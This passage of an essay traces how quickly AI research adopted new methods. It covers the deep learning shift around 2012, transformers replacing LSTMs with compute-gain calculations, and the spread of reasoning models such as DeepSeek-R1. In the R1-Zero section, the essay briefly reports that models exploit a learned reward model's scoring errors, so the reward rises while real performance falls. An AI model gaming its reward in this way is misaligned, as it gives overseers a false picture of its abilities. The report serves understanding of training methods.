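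Authors in other areas felt misjudged too. *An ICML reject*, a post on the machine learning blog hunch.net, disputes the rejection of a paper on Searn, a method for predicting structured outputs such as the grammar of a sentence. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had faulted the paper for omitting comparisons with earlier work. According to the post, the paper compared Searn with newer work that superseded one of the missing comparisons, but the post admits a mistake about another.

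The best-known complaint about reviews of neural network papers is LeCun's 2012 open letter withdrawing a paper from the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR). The paper described a system for scene parsing, which means labelling every pixel of a picture as road, sky, building and so on. LeCun said the system beat all published results on three standard datasets and ran about ten times faster than its competitors. He said the reviewers gave the paper very low scores and even counted it as a weakness that the system learned its features. He announced that he would stop submitting to computer vision conferences.

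If his account is accurate, it is the kind of evidence needed to support the inertia explanation. But he wrote it as an angry author, and other researchers accepted the work quickly. *Scene Parsing with Multiscale Feature Learning, Purity Trees, and Optimal Covers* (2012) appeared at ICML that June.

LeCun had been a programme chair of CVPR in 2006, according to the conference's biography of him for his 2015 plenary talk, so he was not an outsider either. Rejections continued after deep learning had become dominant. Analytics India Magazine quoted him in 2021 as saying that NeurIPS had turned down a number of his papers over the years.

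Poor matching of papers to the people who judged them may account for part of the problem. In 2012, CVPR divided 1,933 submissions among 45 area chairs, about 43 each, with the help of a program that counted words. A paper on an unfashionable method could easily have reached people who knew little about it.

Supporters of neural networks disagree about how badly the field treated them. In their 2015 review of deep learning in *Nature*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton wrote that mainstream researchers had largely abandoned convolutional networks until the ImageNet contest of 2012, which "precipitated the rapid adoption" of deep learning in computer vision. Schmidhuber called this misleading in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*. He pointed to the 2011 traffic-sign contest, which his group won with a third of the error rate of the nearest competing program, which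 LeCun had helped to write. Both sides want credit for the revival, but two neural network groups competed for first place in 2011, so not everybody had abandoned the method.

### CIFAR, a new name and a new conference

In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) began funding a programme on neural computation under Hinton, with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal among its members. The money was modest and paid largely for meetings. LeCun recalls on his website that Radford Neal, a statistician who had applied Bayesian methods to neural networks, gave a talk at a CIFAR workshop that year. The meetings therefore included people who knew the rival approaches well.

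The programme could not have supplied the computing power or the labelled images that AlexNet needed. It probably helped a few groups keep training students and exchanging methods when their work was hard to publish. Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland won its contests without being part of the programme, so membership was not necessary for good results. But Hinton, who directed the programme, also supervised the two students who built AlexNet.

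The label "deep learning" spread after 2006, when Hinton and others published a method of training neural networks one layer at a time. The word "deep" distinguished the work from most earlier research on neural networks, which had used a single hidden layer because researchers had trouble training more than two or three. The label also let authors avoid the phrase "neural networks", which had been correlated with rejection at NIPS. It is unknown whether reviewers treated papers better because of the new name, since it arrived together with new methods and better results.

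In 2013 LeCun, Bengio and others founded the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), where reviewers were likely to know the subject. It also made reviewing more open. Hugging Face hosts records of the first conference, which include reviews and authors' replies visible to everyone. In one reply, Danqi Chen, Richard Socher and their co-authors thank the reviewers and say they have added an important comparison with an earlier method.

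ICLR came too late to have caused the breakthrough of 2012, and the people behind the conference were mostly insiders. Bao and colleagues found that 65 researchers who had published at ICML or NeurIPS in the previous decade contributed to 77.3% of the papers accepted at the first ICLR. They also used keywords from abstracts to identify the 50 topics that ICLR emphasised most compared with its rivals. Over the following decade, these topics became steadily more common at ICML and NeurIPS, and traditional topics declined there before they declined in machine learning research as a whole.

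### The persistence paradox

Bao and colleagues also studied what happened to researchers who stayed close to their earlier work. They looked at 5,359 researchers who had published at least one paper at ICML or NeurIPS between 2003 and 2012, and tracked their work at the two conferences until 2022.

They measured this with SPECTER2, a language model that converts a paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers, with similar lists for papers on related topics. For each year, they compared a researcher's new papers with all of that researcher's earlier ones. A single paper looks misleadingly different from a collection of twenty, so they randomly sampled the larger set to match the size of the smaller one, repeated this 1,000 times and averaged the results. The score, called persistence, runs from 0 to 100 and averaged about 41. Someone who applied deep learning to a problem they had studied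 with SVMs would get a lower score than someone who kept using SVMs.

The measures of a researcher's success were the number of papers they published each year and the average citation rank of those papers among all papers at the same conference that year. The statistical model compared each researcher with themselves in other years and controlled for general changes over time, the researcher's earlier performance, and the number and standing of their co-authors.

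Before 2013, persistence had almost no association with citation rank. From 2013, each additional point of persistence was associated with a drop in citation rank of 0.16 to 0.20 percentile points, depending on which other factors the model included. With all of these factors included, ten additional points were associated with a drop of about 1.8 percentile points. Ten additional points were also associated with about 0.28 more papers per year.

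The penalty is therefore small, and the most persistent researchers still scored highest when Bao and colleagues multiplied the number of papers by their citation rank. Part of the link between persistence and output may be an artefact. For a researcher with ten new papers, the program compares ten papers with ten, and large samples of one person's work may resemble each other more than single papers do.

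The penalty also grew slowly, from close to zero in 2013–2015 to 0.28 in 2022, the only year in which it is statistically significant on its own. Researchers lost little by continuing to work on older methods for a few years after AlexNet.

Among previously successful researchers, mainly the prolific ones adapted more slowly. Each additional paper in the previous year was associated with three to four more points of persistence, while moving from the lowest citation rank to the highest was associated with less than two. A productive routine seems to have discouraged change far more than highly cited work did.

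These are associations, and researchers chose whether to change direction. Those who moved may have had skills that transferred easily to deep learning. Bao and colleagues tried to account for this by matching 926 pairs of researchers with similar records before 2013. In each pair, one researcher later changed direction less than the other. The more persistent researchers published 0.84 more papers per year, but their citation rank was only about one percentile point lower, a difference that could be due to chance. The fullest model explains only about 3% of the variation in citation rank.

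About a fifth of the penalty reflects topic popularity, since papers on declining subjects attract fewer citations whoever writes them. The data cannot separate reviewers' preferences from real differences in quality. The main estimate also excludes about half of the original group, leaving 2,739 researchers, because a persistence score requires publications in more than one year. If everyone who stopped publishing at these conferences had no impact afterwards, the penalty would disappear. Bao and colleagues consider that assumption extreme, since the people who left mostly had weaker records but were not noticeably more or less persistent.

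The sample is a more serious limitation for explaining the timing of the shift. It includes only people already in the field by 2012, so it cannot show how much of deep learning's growth came from newcomers. The study also measures how much researchers lost by staying with old methods after the shift, and does not test whether attachment to those methods had delayed it.

### Planck's principle

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested a version of this idea in the life sciences. They compared the narrow fields of 452 eminent scientists who died while still active between 1975 and 2003 with similar fields whose leading scientists survived.

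After a scientist died, publications by former collaborators fell by 20.7%, while those by people who had never worked with the scientist rose by 8.6%. Within five years the rise offset the fall. The new authors mostly came from outside the field and worked on its central questions, but drew on newer ideas. The increase was largest among the most highly cited papers. The new authors did not publish more in total, so some of this work replaced what they would have done elsewhere.

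The dead scientists had rarely been in a position to block newcomers. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on grant review panels for the National Institutes of Health, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders did not want to challenge a dominant figure. Fewer outsiders entered the field where the scientist's collaborators sat on funding panels, although the evidence for this is less certain.

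Azoulay and colleagues' evidence about causes is stronger than Bao and colleagues' because researchers do not choose when to die. It is less relevant to AI, though, because they studied ordinary progress within an established framework, and they warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure. They also note that earlier studies of paradigm shifts found little support for the claim that established scientists accept new theories more slowly.

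AI does not fit Planck's description well. The leading SVM researchers were still alive and working when deep learning took over, and the change in computer vision took about two years, far too little time for a new generation to replace the old one. Hinton was 64 when his students won the ImageNet contest. Bao and colleagues found almost no relationship between the length of a researcher's career and the citation rank of their papers.

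Deterrence may still have mattered before 2012. A student choosing a thesis topic in 2005 could be put off neural networks by what the main conferences published and which professors were hiring, without ever receiving a hostile review. This kind of inertia leaves no rejected papers, so evidence from the reviewing disputes could understate it.

### Was the scepticism reasonable?

In the late 1990s, choosing SVMs over neural networks was sensible. Both methods performed about equally well on handwritten digits, and SVMs were easier to train and better understood. By 2003 a neural network built by Simard and colleagues had the best result on the standard MNIST test, with an error rate of 0.4%, but the best SVM was at 0.56%, a difference of 16 digits in 10,000. They attributed their success mainly to enlarging the training set with distorted copies of the original images, a method that helps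 less with photographs.

Scepticism became harder to justify after 2009, as deep networks did well in speech recognition and won the traffic-sign contest. By early 2012 a reviewer who counted learned features as a fault was judging by the standards of the old paradigm. But these results came so late that researchers' neglect of them explains little of the lag.

Scepticism may have had a larger effect if it discouraged people from looking for evidence. A researcher in 2000 could have had good reasons to work on SVMs, but that does not mean almost the whole field should have done so. With less scepticism, a few more groups might have collected large labelled datasets earlier, or tried graphics cards as soon as they were fast enough. That might have produced a convincing result a few years before 2012.

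Reviewers changed quickly after that result. Researchers had once struggled to publish papers on convolutional networks, but by the 2015 CVPR meeting, reviewers expected papers on other methods to include a comparison with one.

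## From recurrent networks to transformers, 2014–2023

Convolutional networks suited photographs, which can be cropped to a fixed size, but sentences vary in length, and the meaning of one word may depend on another far away. From 2014, machine translation researchers therefore relied mainly on recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and carry a memory forward. In 2017 eight researchers at Google published the transformer, a design without recurrence that soon replaced recurrent networks in language research. This case is unusually good for testing the hardware explanation because a later group trained both designs under similar conditions and counted the operations.

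### Why an LSTM trains one word at a time

The best-known recurrent network was the long short-term memory (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997. Let *x*ₜ be the list of numbers that represents the word at position *t*. The network also keeps a memory, *c*ₜ, and an output, *h*ₜ, and updates them at each word:

*c*ₜ = *k*ₜ·*c*ₜ₋₁ + *i*ₜ·*u*ₜ

*h*ₜ = *o*ₜ·tanh(*c*ₜ)

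Here *u*ₜ is new information the network could store, and tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. The other three symbols are "gates", numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much old memory to keep (*k*ₜ), how much new information to add (*i*ₜ) and how much of the memory to pass on (*o*ₜ). The network uses learned weights to compute *u*ₜ and the gates from *x*ₜ and the previous output, *h*ₜ₋₁. If *k*ₜ stays close to 1, the error signal can travel back over many words without vanishing, as it tended to in earlier recurrent networks.

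Training is slow because each step depends on *h*ₜ₋₁. The network cannot compute the gates for word 100 until it has finished word 99, even though the whole training text is available from the start. The backward pass has the same restriction in the opposite direction. A text of 1,000 words therefore takes 1,000 sequential steps forward and 1,000 back, however many processors the computer has.

A GPU can still work on many texts at once. If a batch of 25,000 words is made up of 25-word sentences, the GPU can process 1,000 words at each step, one from each sentence. If it is made up of 1,000-word documents, the GPU can process only 25 words at a time, and most of its processors are idle. Larger batches would help, but *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) points out that memory limits their size when the texts are long.

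### How attention works

In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added a mechanism called attention to a recurrent translation network, letting the network draw directly on any word of the source sentence. The transformer also uses attention but has no recurrence.

For each word, a transformer computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value, by multiplying the list of numbers that represents the word by three learned matrices. To score how relevant each word is to a given word, it multiplies the given word's query by each word's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The given word's new representation is the weighted average of all the values.

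Suppose that in "the dog barked because it was hungry", the word "it" has a score of 2 with "dog" and 0 with "barked" and "hungry". Ignoring the other words, softmax gives "dog" a weight of e²/(e² + 1 + 1), or 79%, and the other two share the rest. The new representation of "it" then consists mostly of information about the dog.

If the rows of the matrices *Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values of all the words, the whole calculation is

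Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*)·*V*

where *K*ᵀ is *K* with its rows and columns swapped and *d* is the number of entries in each key. Without the division by √*d*, long keys would produce such large scores that softmax would give nearly all the weight to one word, and the error signal would almost disappear.

Within a layer, the result for word 100 does not depend on the result for word 99, so the computer can process all the words at once. Most of the work is matrix multiplication, which GPUs do well and for which Google had designed its own chips, tensor processing units (TPUs). The hardware and software of the time also influenced the design. An older form of attention computed each score with a small neural network, but Vaswani and colleagues preferred the product of query and key because highly optimised matrix multiplication code made it much faster in practice.

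Attention alone ignores the order of the words, so the transformer adds a pattern of numbers to each word to mark its position. The part that produces text also needs a "mask", which sets the weights of later words to zero. During training, this lets the network predict every word of a text at once, without using that word or any later ones. A trained transformer still has to write new text one word at a time, because each word depends on those before it.

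Attention takes fewer operations than recurrence for short texts but more for long ones. For a text of *n* words, each represented by *m* numbers, an attention layer needs roughly *n*²·*m* operations and a recurrent layer *n*·*m*². With 50 words and 512 numbers per word, attention needs 1.3 million operations and recurrence 13 million. With 10,000 words, attention needs 51 billion and recurrence 2.6 billion. The number of operations attention needs for long texts is one reason for the later interest in state-space models, a family of recurrent designs that can be trained in parallel.

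### Twelve hours on eight GPUs

Vaswani and colleagues trained their English–German translation models on 4.5 million sentence pairs, using one machine with eight Nvidia P100 GPUs. The base model had 65 million parameters and took 12 hours to train, or 100,000 steps of about 0.4 seconds each. The big model had 213 million parameters and took three and a half days. The table compares them with earlier systems by BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a translation matches human ones.

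| System | Design | BLEU | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT, Google's earlier system | Recurrent | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| ConvS2S | Convolutional | 25.2 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Several ConvS2S networks combined | Convolutional | 26.4 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Transformer, base | Attention only | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | Attention only | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The big transformer beat Google's recurrent system by 3.8 points with the same estimated compute. ConvS2S, a convolutional network, can also process all the words of a text at once during training, but the base transformer scored two points higher with about a third of the compute. The ability to train in parallel therefore cannot have been the transformer's only advantage.

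Vaswani and colleagues made a rough estimate of training compute by multiplying the training time by the number of GPUs and by an estimate of each chip's sustained speed. If a recurrent network left half of a GPU idle, the idle half still counted as compute. The table therefore doesn't show whether a design needs fewer operations or keeps the chips busier.

The figures are good enough to show that hardware did not delay the transformer for long. The base model needed about seven times as much compute as AlexNet. At the speed AlexNet's two graphics cards reached in 2012, training the base model would have taken about 38 days, perhaps longer because the cards' small memories would have required smaller batches. A university group could have managed that, and the standard translation dataset dates from 2014, so for the last few years before 2017 researchers lacked the design rather than hardware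 or data.

### Compute-equivalent gain as a function

A fairer comparison counts the operations that each design performs. The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better algorithm cuts the compute needed for the same performance. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats this factor as a function, *f*(*C*), because it can change with the size of the training run. If the old method reaches some level of performance with compute *C*, the new one reaches it with *C*/*f*(*C*).

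A language model's performance is usually measured by its loss. The model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, so a loss of 5.3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 200. No model can reach a loss of zero, because text is partly unpredictable. Gundlach and colleagues estimated this irreducible part at 1.9 for their data. In their experiments, the rest of the loss fell as a power of compute.

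Let the reducible loss be *aC*^(−α) for the old method and *bC*^(−β) for the new one. Both reach the same performance when

*a*·*C*^(−α) = *b*·(*C*/*f*)^(−β)

Rearranging gives (*C*/*f*)^β = (*b*/*a*)·*C*^α. Taking the β-th root of both sides and solving for *f* gives

*f*(*C*) = (*a*/*b*)^(1/β) · *C*^(1 − α/β)

If the exponents are equal, *C* cancels and the gain is the same at every scale. If β is larger than α, the new method's loss falls faster, so its advantage grows with compute.

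Gundlach and colleagues found *a* = 39.7 and α = 0.067 for the LSTM, and *b* = 86.2 and β = 0.093 for a modern transformer. With these values, *f*(*C*) is about 0.00024·*C*^0.28, so the gain nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute.

| LSTM compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Transformer compute for the same loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 3.9 | 2.7 × 10¹⁴ | 3.7 |
| 10¹⁷ | 2.9 | 7.4 × 10¹⁵ | 14 |
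| 10¹⁹ | 2.1 | 2.0 × 10¹⁷ | 49 |
| 10²¹ | 1.6 | 5.6 × 10¹⁸ | 180 |

The last two rows are outside the range of the LSTM experiments. These gains differ somewhat from those Gundlach and colleagues report because the published coefficients are rounded.

### A lead that grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text, tuning the training step size separately for each design. A transformer reached a loss of 5.3 with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, and an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute. To reach a second, lower loss, the LSTM needed 29 times as much compute as the transformer. Extrapolating to 2017 training budgets suggests that it would need about 77 times as much.

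The transformer was already ahead in small runs, so more compute only increased its lead. The fitted curves for the two designs cross at only about 10¹³ FLOP, which AlexNet's graphics cards could have completed in ten seconds. With Moravec's text-reading programs, by contrast, faster machines changed which approach won.

These gains are measured in operations rather than hours, so they do not depend on how well either design suits a GPU. The transformer's faster training on parallel chips is a further advantage. Seol (2026), in *The Giant Hippocampus*, invokes Hooker's hardware lottery and argues that GPUs made the transformer "the path of least resistance rather than the principled choice". That may help explain why researchers applied the design to images and sound. For text, the transformer would have outperformed the LSTM even on a machine that ran both equally well.

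Slow hardware could still have hidden the difference. A month of training on a 1998 workstation would have involved about 10¹⁴ operations, and the fitted gain at that budget is only about 2, compared with about 21 at AlexNet's training budget. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* makes the general point that growing compute makes a better design easier to recognise, because even a poor implementation of it then beats a carefully tuned rival. Cheaper compute may therefore have helped researchers notice that attention was worth pursuing.

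### The Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling rules

For 2023, Gundlach and colleagues assume a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and extrapolate a gain of 352×. They compare the LSTM with a 2017-style transformer whose developers follow the "Kaplan" rule for dividing compute between parameters and training text, so this figure does not continue the earlier series.

Training a network takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the total compute is *C* ≈ 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. With fixed compute, a larger network has to train on less text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most additional compute into larger networks, with *N* growing as *C*^0.73 and *D* as *C*^0.27. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found a more even split, with *N* growing roughly as *C*^0.45 and *D* as *C*^0.55. Researchers call this the Chinchilla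 rule, after the model Hoffmann's team trained with it. Ten times the compute would train a network 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text under the Kaplan rule, and one 2.8 times as large on 3.5 times as much text under the Chinchilla rule.

The two rules perform about equally well at 10²⁰ FLOP, but Gundlach and colleagues calculate that switching to the Chinchilla rule reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at their 2023 budget. They attribute another 2.6× to all the other innovations they counted. Together with the move from the LSTM to the transformer, these gains multiply to about 3,360×. That move accounts for 72% of the total on a logarithmic scale, where factors add up.

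Improvements to the transformer itself contributed surprisingly little. When Gundlach and colleagues replaced four components of a modern transformer with older versions, the compute needed rose by a factor of 1.33, rather than the 3.55 suggested by tests of the individual components. They compare such tests to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might run worse there than it did in a Model T, which would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

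### Problems with the 2023 estimate

The LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extends the curve by about five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* treats this as a serious weakness, since the relationship between gains and scale could change beyond the measured range. Gundlach and colleagues tested the estimate's sensitivity by making the difference between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller. When they held the curve fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×. When they changed only the exponent, it ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×, although this also altered the predictions for runs they had measured. The experiments are good evidence that the transformer's lead grows with compute, but they leave its size in 2023 uncertain by roughly a factor of ten either way.

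The LSTMs had only one layer. Gundlach and colleagues also tried two layers and got worse results at every scale, which agrees with earlier studies of small LSTMs but is weak evidence about large ones. Some of the recurrent translators that the transformer outperformed in 2017 had many layers, and an engineer with a 2023 budget would be unlikely to have used just one. The LSTM training also propagated errors back through only 32 tokens, while the transformer was trained on sequences of 128. Researchers have spent years finding good settings for large transformers and very little time on large LSTMs. These limitations suggest that the true gap in 2023 would have been smaller than the extrapolated one, but they give little reason to think the gap would have closed.

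The study left out xLSTM, a later redesign of the LSTM, so its results do not apply to recurrent networks in general. A recurrent network from the 2020s might scale much better than one from 2012.

The estimated gain from mixture-of-experts models is also doubtful. These are transformers that divide part of the network into many sub-networks and use only a few for each token. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a constant gain of 2×. Forethought cites studies that estimate 7× at 10²² FLOP and 20× at 10²⁰, with the gain rising as compute grows. If the right figure for 2023 is 7×, the transformer's share of the total falls from 72% to about 63%.

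### Other estimates of algorithmic progress

Most other researchers have estimated algorithmic progress from published models instead of controlled experiments. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) concluded that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, or almost threefold a year. That is 6.5 times the total Gundlach and colleagues reached. Epoch AI lists other central estimates of 3× to 20× a year, with very wide error margins. Some of these methods assume that all laboratories have equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high.

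Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. The series appears to improve by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but its gain over ordinary transformers stays constant at 2×. An estimate that uses an old method as its baseline can therefore show steady progress for years after the last invention, simply because budgets keep growing.

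A competing explanation is that better data drove most of the progress. According to Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, laboratories largely scaled up models and data in 2022–2024, and changes to the algorithms have begun to matter more since. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compare model designs and training texts from 2019 with those from about 2025. The older texts were about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The newer ones cover far more of the web, and their makers trained classifiers to select passages likely to improve a model. Patel and Han found that the change in data mattered more than the change in model design.

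This does not contradict the case for the transformer, since the old and new models in the comparison are both transformers. It also fits the small gain of 1.33× that Gundlach and colleagues measured from updating the design. But they ran no experiments on data and took their estimate of its gain, about 3×, from earlier studies, so they may have underestimated data's contribution.

### Why this shift took years

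*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* dates the replacement of the LSTM to 2017 and 2018. By 2020 the best-known language model was GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion parameters. The lag was therefore about one to three years if counted from June 2017. It was at most six years if counted from the attention mechanism of 2014, compared with 26 years for the version of backpropagation published in 1986.

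The main difference from backpropagation is that the hardware and data were ready before the transformer was invented. *Attention Is All You Need* introduced the design and reported a record on a test that researchers who used recurrent networks had chosen themselves, so sceptics could not easily dismiss the result as a curiosity. Anyone with a few GPUs could check it within days, using the public code instead of writing their own.

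Researchers also had less to lose than the designers of image features had in 2012. Those who moved from LSTMs to transformers kept backpropagation, dropout, ReLUs and most of their software, and many already used attention. Money does not explain the speed of the change, because the investment boom that followed ChatGPT began only at the end of 2022.

The transformer's lag is shorter than backpropagation's partly because it is counted from a later stage of development. The transformer combined mostly familiar parts, and its lag is measured from the publication of the combination. Measured the same way, AlexNet's lag is about two years, from the 2012 contest to the 2014 one. In both cases researchers changed their methods soon after a convincing result. Decades of work had made AlexNet's result possible, and the transformer built on that work.

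## Reasoning models since 2022: a shift on existing hardware

The transformer replaced recurrent networks within a few years, and reasoning models spread even faster. A reasoning model is a language model that writes a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. OpenAI released the first widely used one in September 2024, and several competitors had their own by the following spring. All of them used transformers and ran on chips that the companies already had. This shows how quickly a method can spread when it doesn't require new hardware.

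### Learning from checked answers

Language models start with pre-training, the longest stage of their training, in which they learn to predict the next token of existing text. This teaches them to imitate what people have written, correct or not. Written solutions also tend to leave out the false starts and checking that went into them.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. This requires a way to check the result, but nobody has to supply the intermediate steps.

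The Chinese company DeepSeek uses a version called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes a group of answers to each question. If *r* is the reward for one answer, its advantage is

*A* = (*r* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Training makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely, while limiting the size of each update. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

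### From a prompt to an industry standard

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues found that language models solved more problems when the prompt included examples with worked steps. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues got a similar effect by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. Neither method involved training. The same year, Eric Zelikman and colleagues had a model write out its reasoning, kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, trained the model on it and repeated the process. The basic loop of generating, checking and training was therefore public more than two years before o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

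OpenAI announced o1-preview on 12 September 2024 in *Learning to reason with LLMs*. The main test was the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students. With one attempt per problem, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the problems, o1-preview solved 44.6%, and the full o1 model solved 74.4%. OpenAI did not publish the training method in any detail. It also hid the raw chains of thought from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

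This secrecy did not delay competitors for long. Alibaba released a preview of a reasoning model before the end of 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, with its weights and a description of its training. Anthropic followed in February. In March, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook o1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many tests. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, written when OpenAI's next model, o3, was new, already describes industry adoption as widespread.

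The lag was about three years counting from the 2022 work, or roughly half a year counting from o1-preview. These dates come from product releases, but the distinction between industry and research matters less here than it did for LeCun's cheque reader, because most developers of the largest language models work for the companies that sell them.

### R1-Zero

DeepSeek also trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, to see how much RL could improve a model by itself. The team started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pre-trained model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). Developers usually fine-tune such a model on worked solutions before RL, but the team skipped that stage because it suspected that human examples would limit what the model could discover.

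The team prompted the model only to write some reasoning followed by an answer. Half of the reward depended on whether the answer was correct and half on whether the model had used the required format. For mathematics, a program compared the answer with the known one, and for code it ran a set of tests. The team avoided using a second neural network to score answers, because models learn to exploit its scoring errors. When the team did use one to score general helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell.

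At each training step, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. Words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common, although part of that increase may reflect the longer answers.

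R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese partway through. To make R1 more usable, the team added several thousand examples of readable reasoning and alternated RL with fine-tuning. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, barely more than R1-Zero, so RL alone had produced nearly all of the mathematical gain.

The team admits its filters may have missed paraphrased versions of some 2024 problems in the pre-training text. But R1 also solved 75% of the 2025 exam, which took place after its training, compared with 13% for GPT-4o.

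Longer answers alone do not explain the improvement. On a set of 2024 competition problems, GPT-4o used an average of 711 tokens and solved 24.7%, while R1 used 8,793 and solved 61.8%. Taking GPT-4o's most common answer from 16 attempts hardly improved its score, even though this used more tokens than R1.

### What had been missing

RL predates reasoning models. In 2017 AlphaZero learned to play chess and other board games at a superhuman level by playing against itself, without human examples. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, an interview on an investor's website, describes combining language models with this kind of RL as a "holy grail" for many leading laboratories.

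Reliable checkers also existed already, at least in mathematics and programming, where comparing two numbers or running a test program was enough. Collecting the questions took work, and DeepSeek had to generate its own tests for thousands of programming problems. It left out mathematical proofs because they were too hard to check automatically. These difficulties limited where the method could be used but would not have prevented an earlier demonstration.

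A capable pre-trained model was much more necessary. If a model solves a question 15% of the time, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is correct is 93%. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is 0.16%, and nearly all of the computation is wasted. AlphaZero's approach of starting from random weights would not have worked, because such a model would almost never write a correct solution to a mathematics problem.

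Controlled experiments support this explanation. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human chess games, fine-tuned them on chains of possible moves, and then trained them with RL on chess puzzles. Models that predicted human games better before RL performed better after it, and those with more pre-training improved faster. A billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. But even the smaller chess models improved under RL, so there was no sharp threshold below which the method failed.

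The computing power to generate enough text for DeepSeek's experiment was available well before 2024. Training R1-Zero took about eight days on 512 Nvidia H800 GPUs. By Epoch AI's conversion for similar chips, that is roughly 10²³ FLOP, about a third of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

DeepSeek's base model took more compute to train. Epoch AI estimates 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the figure for GPT-3. If the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year, the recent rate Epoch AI gives, they would have reached that level in early 2022. A model trained with the same compute in 2022 would have been weaker than DeepSeek's, because training text and methods improved in the meantime. A suitable base model therefore probably became possible between 2022 and 2024.

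That leaves at most about two years for deciding to try and finding a recipe. OpenAI had reportedly been working on reasoning models since 2023, so hesitation doesn't account for all of this time. Applying R1-Zero's recipe to a base model from 2020 or 2022 would show more precisely how much of the delay was avoidable.

### Why it spread within months

Laboratories did not have to replace much to train reasoning models with RL. Many already used RL to make chatbots more helpful, so they had the software and the people. GRPO simplified a 2017 method by removing an extra network usually about as large as the model. DeepSeek generated R1-Zero's answers with vLLM, a free program for running language models. As Lawfare put it, the new algorithms were just "lines of code", and using them did not take massive amounts of compute at first.

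The first improvements were also cheap. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 on this stage was "enough to get huge gains". In a passage quoted by BGR, he added that several companies could produce such models if they started from a strong pre-trained one. DeepSeek estimates that R1, including R1-Zero, cost $294,000, assuming a rent of $2 per GPU-hour. This figure excludes the base model, staff and earlier experiments, so a newcomer would have had to spend far more.

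The companies' organisation also helped, because the same firm could pre-train a model, apply RL to it and sell the result without first convincing a conference committee or a grant panel. Researchers elsewhere could test DeepSeek's claims on the released model. Institutional inertia could slow this shift in few of the ways it could in computer vision before 2012.

Existing hardware suited the start of the shift better than its later stages. SemiAnalysis' *Distillation is better than RL for small models* reports new bottlenecks across the computing infrastructure as companies scale up RL. DeepSeek had already encountered one with R1, making little use of RL for software engineering because checking each answer took too long, and R1 improved little on those tasks.

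### Compute and the acceleration of 2024

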